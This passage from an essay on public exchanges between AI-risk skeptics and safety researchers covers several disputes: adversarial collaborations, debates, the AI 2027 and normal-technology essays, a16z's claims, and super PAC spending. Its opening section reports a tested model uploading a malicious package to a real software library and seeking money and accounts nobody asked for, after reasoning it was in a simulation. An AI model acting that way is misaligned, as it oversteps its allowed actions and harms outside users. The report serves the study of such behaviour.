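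In its September assessment, however, Anthropic withdrew part of its explanation. It had originally accepted the models' written reasoning, which often called the internet a simulation. Its researchers later reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the most worrying incident, in which the model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. When they edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic based its judgement that the behaviour was misaligned partly on these experiments.

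Skeptics have to explain this result, because a better sandbox would have contained the behaviour without removing it. As of early December 2026, LeCun, Mitchell and Ng do not seem to have replied publicly to these experiments.

A skeptic could reasonably reply that Anthropic itself believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. The skeptic could add that Anthropic supports slowing down AI development, so outsiders should wait for the independent investigation it has agreed to with the evaluation organisation METR. The problem also seems to respond to training. In a simulation based on the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. This partly supports LeCun's 2019 claim that designers can correct bad behaviour as it appears.

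But Russell's argument still applies even though the agents did what people asked, because his coffee robot also does what people ask. To complete its exercise, Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number so that it could register an email address and then an account for publishing its package. Nobody had asked for these steps. They were instrumental subgoals, and some involved acquiring resources. The incident is not evidence of self-preservation, since Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight.

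Both sides of Mitchell's dispute with Russell can find support here too. According to Anthropic's July report, Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Russell could point out that the model knew the rule and broke it. Mitchell could reply that a system that reasons so badly about the date lacks common sense and is far from superintelligent.

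The incidents also bear on LeCun's 2019 argument that the discussion was premature because nobody had a good design for a machine that could devise new strategies for reaching a goal in the real world. The models in these tests did something very similar, working for 10 to 34 hours at a time. LeCun could say that they are not driven by objectives in his technical sense, but he would need to explain why that makes them safer.

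In 2023, LeCun expected careful testing in sandboxes to protect people from powerful systems. The 2026 incidents occurred during such testing, and Anthropic discovered the earliest of them months later. LeCun now says that leading laboratories design their sandboxes horribly. If he is right, that is evidence against his assumption that the people who build powerful AI will be careful. He can still argue that the damage was limited and that the laboratories are learning from the incidents, but Bengio's last reply in 2019 was that mistakes might not stay small enough to learn from.

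## Published exchanges between skeptics and safety researchers

LeCun's arguments with Russell and Yudkowsky took place on social media, but other exchanges have had editors, moderators or organisers. In a real exchange, both sides address the same question, each can answer what the other said, and someone records what either side conceded. The record matters most to outsiders, who otherwise cannot tell whether a claim survived criticism or its proponent dropped it.

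### A magazine article and its reply

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Etzioni had asked fellows of the main American association for AI research when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. He concluded that the last two groups, 92.5 per cent of respondents, considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

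That November, the magazine published a reply by Russell and Allan Dafoe, who studies the governance of AI. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so the article treated one of the best-known people warning about the risk as evidence that experts saw no threat. Etzioni's main target was *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom says explicitly that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near. Dafoe and Russell added that the same answers could have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts considered superintelligence inevitable.

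The reply reached the same readers as the original and corrected a specific mistake, which most social media arguments don't do. But the two articles largely addressed different questions. Etzioni presented evidence about timing, while Dafoe and Russell argued that a distant danger can still deserve work now. In 2020 Etzioni wrote another article for the magazine, listing achievements, such as fully self-driving cars, that would warn people that human-level AI was approaching. Naming such evidence is a form of uptake, although the article again concerned when AI would arrive and not what it would do.

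### The Munk debate

In June 2023 the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. About 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion before the debate, and support fell by three or four percentage points afterwards. The skeptics won because the rules give victory to the side that gains support.

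A change this small says little about who argued better. The side that starts with a majority also has more supporters to lose. Suppose both sides were equally persuasive, and 10 per cent of each side's supporters switched to the other. Agreement would fall from 67 per cent to

67 − 6.7 + 3.3 = 63.6 per cent,

which is about what happened. The second vote may also have missed many people, since one attendee reported that the voting page would not load. The audience had chosen to attend, so its opinions do not represent the public's either.

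The motion also combined several questions. LeCun argued that nobody would be stupid enough to build a superintelligent machine without knowing how to control it. Mitchell argued that uncontrollable AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future, and also made the distraction argument. These arguments can conflict, because LeCun's implies there would be a danger if somebody were careless enough. On the other side, Bengio stressed his own uncertainty and the danger of malicious people using AI, while Tegmark pressed his opponents for probabilities. Someone who voted against the motion might have accepted LeCun's argument, Mitchell's or neither.

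The debaters could answer one another directly, and the debate brought a technical dispute to a large audience. But its format rewarded persuasion, so none of the four had much reason to concede a point, and none is known to have changed position because of it.

### An experiment in disagreeing carefully

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, tried to remove the incentive to win through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues organised it in 2023 and described it the following year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. The concerned participants were all specialists in AI or its risks, while most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

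Over eight weeks, the participants typically spent dozens of hours reading and discussing each other's arguments and revising their forecasts. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25 to 20 per cent. The skeptics' median stayed close to 0.1 per cent.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. They wanted questions that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the organisers calculated that learning the answer to a top crux would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point.

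Much of the disagreement was about the more distant future. Both groups thought that very powerful AI would probably exist by 2100, but they disagreed about how quickly it would arrive, whether it would develop dangerous goals and how well people would respond. The skeptics also gave more weight to the general rule that drastic changes are rare. When the organisers asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or wellbeing, the median estimates were much closer, at 30 per cent for the skeptics and 40 per cent for the concerned group.

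These skeptics had studied the arguments for weeks, so their disagreement is stronger evidence than Field's survey that ignorance of the arguments does not explain all skepticism. The organisers found little sign that misunderstanding was the main cause of the disagreement. But 22 people are a small sample, and superforecasters are not conference researchers, so this doesn't show that a machine learning researcher who has never read the arguments would stay skeptical after reading them.

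### What podcast guests disagree about

Researchers can also compare opponents' arguments without bringing the opponents together. In *Why They Disagree*, revised in September 2026, the management scholars Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about the effects of AI, along with the premises supporting each one. In 76 per cent of cases, the argument depended on at least one premise the speaker had not stated.

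Speakers stated nearly all of their facts and forecasts, but left unstated about a third of their causal claims and about 40 per cent of their definitions and value judgements. These unstated premises resemble the background assumptions Longino wants critics to expose. A critic who answers only what a podcast guest said aloud will often miss a premise the conclusion depends on.

For existential risk, the researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82 per cent of the pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. The researchers then used the models to look for root disagreements, which would remain even if the others were resolved. The table compares these with the premises that the speakers used. Definitions make up the small remainder.

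| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed new technologies, and Yampolskiy replies in effect that extinction would leave no time to develop one.

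The results match the researchers' reading of an earlier adversarial collaboration. They say it produced little convergence but traced the dispute more to disagreements about causes and forecasts than to values. This is encouraging because evidence can eventually change a forecast, while a conflict of values may need a compromise. But the podcast's host chose the guests, and people may not openly express the values they hold. Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. This supports the extraction, but it does not show that speakers believed the unstated premises a language model supplied.

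### From rival essays to a joint one

The longest exchange began with two publications that happened to appear within two weeks of each other. One of them, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), describes a future in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. Kokotajlo and his colleagues invited people to argue with the scenario and planned to give prizes for the best alternatives.

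The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, instead compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that even if AI improves very quickly, people and organisations need time to change how they work, which gives society many chances to manage the risks.

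In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not AI skeptics. They reject the scenario of sudden superintelligence and think controlling AI does not seem particularly hard. But they want society to prepare for potentially catastrophic risks, so they are at most moderate skeptics in the sense used here.

#### Replies that missed each other

Daniel Kokotajlo debated both Narayanan and Kapoor, and his co-author Eli Lifland debated Kapoor. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* then disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without solving alignment.

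The two sides came closest to answering each other on how fast AI is spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that people adopt AI slowly where errors are dangerous, citing a hospital tool that missed two thirds of sepsis cases. The AI 2027 team replied that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that figures on doctors' use of AI often include mundane tasks. In a survey by the American Medical Association, only about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. The sides relied on different surveys, and Narayanan and Kapoor said that each seemed to become more certain as more evidence came out.

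On other points the two sides talked past each other. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that there was no reason for evolution to have made people as good at forecasting as possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human ability mainly to tools and training, not biology, so they thought he had answered a claim they did not make. They declined to write a point-by-point reply because they expected to misunderstand him in turn, and said moderated conversations worked better. They had taken part in eight to ten of these over the previous year.

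The conversations and essays produced some concessions. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, Kokotajlo acknowledged in a podcast that his 2021 predictions about AI's social effects had mostly pointed in the wrong direction, although those about the technology had been very accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they should have said more about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. They also wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if recursive self-improvement happened.

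#### What both sides agreed on

In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, another *AI 2027* author, attended a workshop with Nicholas Carlini, who had helped refute the prizewinning privacy paper. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini drafted an essay about what they agreed on, and both teams rewrote it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

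The essay uses "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Its 11 points of agreement include the following:

- Alignment is unsolved, and people should not rely on it as the last line of defence.
- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
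- If developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology.
- A rapid improvement in AI capabilities that happened in secret would be dangerous and could be catastrophic.

Anyone who cites *AI as Normal Technology* as a reason to ignore catastrophic risk therefore has to explain why Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote it, endorsed these statements. The two sides still disagree substantially. Narayanan and Kapoor expect strong AGI to require slow learning from the real world, and they put more trust in methods of control that work even if AI systems are misaligned. The *AI 2027* authors expect those methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

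### A shared forecast and the evidence of 2026

Both teams also expected the world to look much the same in early 2029. People would still do most jobs, and AI systems would "not be able to independently discover new science". The *AI 2027* team only just agreed with this. The median date for strong AGI was 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen.

AI began solving famous mathematical problems within months. De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. In September OpenAI released a proof of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and in October it released hundreds more solutions. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution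 of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

Whether these results contradict the forecast depends partly on what "independently" means, which the joint essay did not define. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge guided the work for months. The Navier-Stokes result also led to a dispute about how much credit belonged to people. But it is hard to attribute hundreds of solutions mainly to human guidance. The forecast already looks wrong for mathematics, more than two years before its date, although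 it could still hold for sciences that depend on slow experiments.

The two teams' agreement on this forecast is weaker evidence than their opposing views might suggest, because both had underestimated progress in at least one field and could not correct a shared mistake by talking to each other.

#### How the AI 2027 team revised its forecasts

The *AI 2027* forecasters have revised their timelines in both directions. Between publishing the scenario and signing the joint essay, all three moved their median dates for strong AGI later by two to four years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace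 a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this meant AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by that date had been less than 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

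Lifland and colleagues said their model had been wrong, listed possible reasons and asked readers for corrections. They clearly revised their view in response to evidence, but outsiders cannot fully check that evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence, shortly before Anthropic's initial public offering.

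#### Whether Narayanan and Kapoor have revised theirs

Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have withdrawn or revised their forecast about new science. Their latest general statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), came out on the same day as Lifland and colleagues' update, ten days before the Riemann announcement. It repeated that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in AI capabilities will.

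But their attention has shifted. In 2025 they said they rarely discussed recursive self-improvement because better technical designs could not remove obstacles in the outside world. In his July 2026 ICML keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended their framework "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement. Measuring progress towards it is now a research priority for the organisation he and Kapoor are founding. They plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers AI agents produced.

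Anthropic has published data on the share of its research that AI has automated. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend and projected that AI could replace the best researchers by late 2027. In an online note about such a chart, Narayanan argued that automating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, and that people will still do the work that is too hard to specify as a task. Better data will not settle the dispute unless the two sides also agree on which measurements would show that one of their causal models is wrong.

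Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably keep their main thesis, because it is about how quickly AI changes society and a mathematical proof does not refute it. They wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make people doubt their views, just as a disappointing product should not make people accept them. But this reasoning does not apply to the joint forecast, which was about what AI systems would be able to do.

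### Which formats changed minds

| Format | Did both sides address one question? | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Magazine reply | Only partly | A correction, but no concession |
| Stage debate | One motion, but several questions | A small change in the audience vote |
| Adversarial collaboration | Yes | Forecasts before and after, with little movement |
| Joint essay | Yes, for the next few years | Eleven agreements and the remaining differences |

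No leading participant is known to have switched sides because of any of these formats. The collaboration and the joint essay clarified the disagreement most, because the participants had to agree on a description of it. The largest recorded change of view, by the *AI 2027* team, followed new evidence about AI research. Observers may be easier to persuade. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had recently expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects it by 2030, after three months of debating the question and watching AI's progress in fields where computers can check the answers.

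An exchange can also show that people disagree less than they seem to. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, expected Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil to clash. Erdil gave a chance of around 20 per cent to an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave it a chance above 50 per cent. They agreed that either number was high enough to require a serious plan.

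Few of these exchanges have appeared in reviewed journals, probably for several reasons. Forecasts can change faster than journals publish. Lifland and colleagues released their November update quickly because they considered it urgent, and peer review could have delayed it until after the events it predicts. Skeptics and safety researchers also often belong to different fields, so no single journal obviously suits both. Researchers get less credit for a joint statement of disagreement than for a new result. In conversation, people can also clear up a misunderstanding in minutes instead of publishing replies to it.

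Journals can still host such exchanges, as one did for Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne and their critics. A reviewer of the joint essay might have asked what "independently" meant, and the answer would have made its forecast easier for readers to judge.

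## Public accountability of industry and venture-capital dismissals

Executives and investors seldom take part in exchanges like these. They dismiss catastrophic risk in essays, podcasts, letters to legislators and election campaigns, where nobody reviews a statement before it is published. Longino designed her criteria for scientific communities, whose members accept shared standards when they join. Venture capitalists have accepted no such standards, so judging their claims requires checks that suit anyone who makes public claims about AI and wants governments to act on them.

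| Check | Question for an outsider |
|---|---|
| Interests are disclosed | Do speakers say what they stand to gain or lose? |
| Claims are precise | Could someone describe a finding that would show the claim to be false? |
| Critics can reach the speaker | Has the speaker faced informed opponents, in person or in print? |
| Errors are corrected | Do speakers tell the original audience when a statement turns out to be wrong? |
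| Forecasts are scored | Does anyone compare the speaker's predictions with events, including the failures? |

Like Longino's criteria, these checks help an outsider decide how far to rely on a statement they cannot verify, but they do not show who is right about AI. A correction has to reach the original audience because a legislator who reads a false claim in a briefing will probably not see its author retract it on social media.

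### Andreessen's case premise by premise

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), calls the fear of AI a moral panic in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which the firm published on its website. But he grants that a moral panic can contain a legitimate concern, and that it is not enough to attack people's motives without considering their arguments.

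Andreessen's main argument is that AI has no goals because it is not alive and did not evolve. The strongest objection is that a machine doesn't need to be alive to act as if it had goals. A chess program is not alive, but it defends its king. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of the essay, points out that Andreessen calls future AI tutors "infinitely compassionate" a few pages before denying that AI wants anything. Andreessen could reply that he was describing how a tutor would behave, not what it would feel. But instrumental convergence is also a claim about behaviour, so he would then be giving up the argument that a machine must be alive to be dangerous.

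Andreessen also calls the warnings unscientific. He asks what would falsify them and how anyone would know that danger was close. These are reasonable questions, and people who warn of catastrophe have not always answered them well. But some of their claims can be tested in advance, as the cruxes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration show. Andreessen offers no similar test of his own view when he writes that AI won't come alive "any more than your toaster will".

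As *Why They Disagree* reconstructs his reasoning, Andreessen added on the Lex Fridman podcast that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. However, in his essay he predicts that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". If that is true, the claim that losing control of AI would be disastrous is hardly extraordinary. On how likely people are to lose control, Andreessen answers that people build, own and use AI, but the laboratories whose models broke into outside systems in 2026 owned those models too. He could still argue that a complete loss of control is very unlikely, but he would need evidence for that estimate.

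Andreessen's last premise is that the feared machine is a contradiction, because it would be clever enough to defeat humanity but too stupid to see that nobody wanted this. This is a cruder version of Mitchell's argument about common sense, and it faces the same objection, that a machine could understand what people want without caring about it. Andreessen is not known to have answered it in print.

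#### Motives, critics and forecasts

Much of the essay is about the people who warn of the risk. Andreessen borrows a distinction from economics between "Baptists", who sincerely want restrictions, and "Bootleggers", who profit from them, as smugglers did when the United States banned alcohol. He suspects that people paid to study AI risk are Bootleggers, and says that their statements "should be processed appropriately". He also calls the movement a cult. Jacobs, who sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, complains that Andreessen calls these people names instead of answering them.

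Readers who apply Andreessen's rule should be equally careful with his own statements. In a letter to a California senator, a16z (2024) disclosed that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies. Andreessen did not hide his interest, since anyone reading the essay on the firm's website could tell that its author was an investor. But in the essay he treats a financial interest as a reason for suspicion only when his opponents have one.

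Critics have had some access to Marc Andreessen. AIwire's *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) reports that he took his message to several podcasts, including that of Sam Harris, who had long warned about AI. Ben Thompson, who interviewed him for Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, wrote that he generally agreed with Andreessen but tried to push him. Written criticism seems to have had less effect. In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a fellow venture investor described the paperclip problem and said he would love to hear a compelling counterargument. Andreessen is not known to have replied. In October 2023 he published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Marcus observed in *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism* that it cited 56 allies and nobody who disagreed.

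Andreessen's forecasts are difficult to score because he predicts an AI tutor for every child, faster economic growth and higher wages without saying by when. He also cites the Pessimists Archive, a collection of past panics about technology, as evidence that alarm is usually mistaken. Jacobs asks where the archive keeps the people who correctly predicted harm. Without them, it can't be used to estimate how often warnings fail.

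More recently, Andreessen argued in a podcast that both utopians and doomers expect change too soon, because the world is messy and contains 8 billion people, according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). This argument resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's view and does not depend on whether machines have goals. It may add to his earlier case rather than replace it, since a16z has also re-released a 2023 conversation about the essay that presents fears of existential catastrophe as misplaced. In May 2026 he told Joe Rogan that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive, according to *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026).

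### The claim that the black-box problem was solved

Developers can read every number inside an AI model but don't know what most of them mean, which is why people call such models black boxes. This matters for catastrophic risk because developers who understood a model's reasoning could check whether it was pursuing a goal they had not intended.

In 2023 a16z told the US President, and then a committee of the UK House of Lords, that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the problem of AI models being opaque "black boxes", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. a16z's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to the Lords committee, also argued that open models help academic researchers and that heavy regulation would give China an advantage.

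Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of AI models, rejected the claim. Their responses appear in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and that it was not a reasonable misinterpretation. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work".

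Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's models with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what each of its numbers meant, whereas interpretability researchers have to work backwards from a finished model. In a late 2024 demonstration, a laboratory called Transluce investigated why a small model answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers found strong activity in parts of the model associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed the activity related to dates and verses, the model answered correctly. The result was impressive, but it explained one mistake in one small model, about a year after a16z had declared the whole problem of interpretability solved.

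At best, a16z's statement exaggerated real progress, but the firm used the word "resolved" to answer a safety concern. Martin Casado, an a16z partner who had also made the claim at a US Senate forum, later acknowledged when pressed that it was not true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to the President along with LeCun and others, said that he "hadn't proofread" it and called the statement "clearly incorrect", but added that he did not care much about the issue.

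These admissions count for something, but they did not correct the record where it mattered. To Yudkowsky and Soares's knowledge, neither a16z nor any signatory told either government that the statement was wrong. Both men have a stake in the dispute because they are prominent advocates of the view that AI could cause extinction. But a single letter of correction would refute their claim.

It is unclear whether the claim influenced anyone. In February 2024 the Lords committee concluded that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, and warned of a "real and growing" risk that large companies would capture regulation (SCL, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024). Both conclusions suit a16z, but the committee could have reached them without believing that anyone had solved the black-box problem.

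### The claim that SB 1047 would send developers to prison

The other claim concerned Senate Bill 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. It would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training an AI model to test it for catastrophic dangers and take precautions. Developers would have had to certify some of this information under penalty of perjury. Opponents used this provision to warn about prison, though their warnings differed.

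The startup investor Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". a16z's claims were more mixed. The introduction to Midha (2024), *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with one of the firm's partners, stated that a developer could be jailed for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new regulator, which is roughly correct if the misrepresentation is deliberate. But Midha also said that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for certain dangerous purposes, and that no rational founder would "risk jail time" to advance AI. The firm also set up a campaign website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

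Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false". Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not qualify. He also called a16z's references to criminal liability misleading, because a16z suggested that the bill covered startups and did not explain that only intentional liars would be at risk. He asked both firms for detailed proposals to improve the bill and said he had not received any.

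a16z replied on 2 August in a letter that Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024) attributes to its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The firm conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury requiring purposeful conduct, although it said that the precise standard was wilfulness. It then gave a better argument. Officers would have to swear to judgements about how large a risk was and whether their precautions might fail, and a prosecutor might later say that they had left out a danger they knew about. The firm also pointed out that some startups do raise more than $100 million to train models, so Wiener was wrong to treat the threshold as excluding all of them. This was a genuine answer to his criticism, even though the firm maintained that it had not misled anyone.

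Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) largely supports Wiener on the law. A perjury conviction in California requires that the defendant wilfully stated something they knew to be false, and such convictions are rare because intent is hard to prove. The commentary also rejects the claim that developers had to prove their models safe, since the bill at one stage asked for "reasonable assurance" and explicitly distinguished this from certainty. But it acknowledges the worry that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the perjury clause, which no court ever interpreted, and it says an earlier draft had real problems with liability for altered models.

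Legislators removed the clause in August and replaced its criminal penalty with California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. The clause had "become ammunition" for Y Combinator's president, Garry Tan, and other opponents, according to GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill on 29 September.

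Neither firm is known to have withdrawn its claim. Removing the clause made the prison warning obsolete, but earlier versions of the warning were still inaccurate. In August 2026 a16z's interview was still online, uncorrected, with its references to jail. Errors about the bill also spread from one opponent to another. The journalist Garrison Lovely writes in *Lies and deception* that Nancy Pelosi approvingly cited criticisms he considers false, made by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and several members of Congress. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other representatives in its letter against the bill. Brookings is more cautious about Li's best-known criticism, that the bill's shutdown requirement would destroy open-source AI, because the wording was ambiguous until the final amendments.

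### Political money and public office

By 2026, AI investors were also trying to influence who wrote the laws. Their main vehicle was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Kate Gage's *The AI factions* (2026) lists its largest backers as Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million. The network wants a single federal law to override state rules on AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its purpose as blocking those state rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them.

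Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an Intercept analysis of campaign records, which found that Leading the Future and its pro-regulation rival, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. He lost in June. Since both sides spent heavily, his defeat doesn't show what either side's money achieved. Bores said the spending drew attention to AI as an issue.

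A former venture capitalist complained in *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* that the advertisements in the campaign against Bores barely mentioned AI. One focused on the claim that Bores had made money from technology for US immigration enforcement, which he said was false. Advertisements like these may affect AI policy, but they make no claim about AI risk that a critic could test.

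Disclosure was also incomplete. Election filings name the large donors, but The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The allegation is unproven, and Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million and still had $34 million available. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the AI super PACs' change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. In November, the super PACs' biggest bet of the general election lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

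Molly White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together. Their side lost nine of the first 12 competitive races with a declared winner. The PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, but these totals include cryptocurrency money and so do not measure Leading the Future alone. The PACs deny that they lost. In a later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White explains that they were undefeated in races their candidates were always going to win. Counting safe seats improves a political fund's record, as obvious predictions improve a forecaster's.

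The investors' opponents also had money. Gage reports that by 6 November groups favouring AI safety or populist restrictions on AI had spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by Leading the Future's side. An election result is also not evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

Some investors have influenced policy from inside government. In March 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar, responded "True" to a 2024 video in which Andreessen accused the Biden administration of trying to centralise control of AI. Sacks added that the officials responsible had since gone to work for Anthropic. The post received nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group that reported it approvingly. Sacks may have been raising a fair question about conflicts of interest, which also applies to an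 investor who makes AI policy. But where former officials work does not show whether their concerns about AI were mistaken.

### What investors can say in their defence

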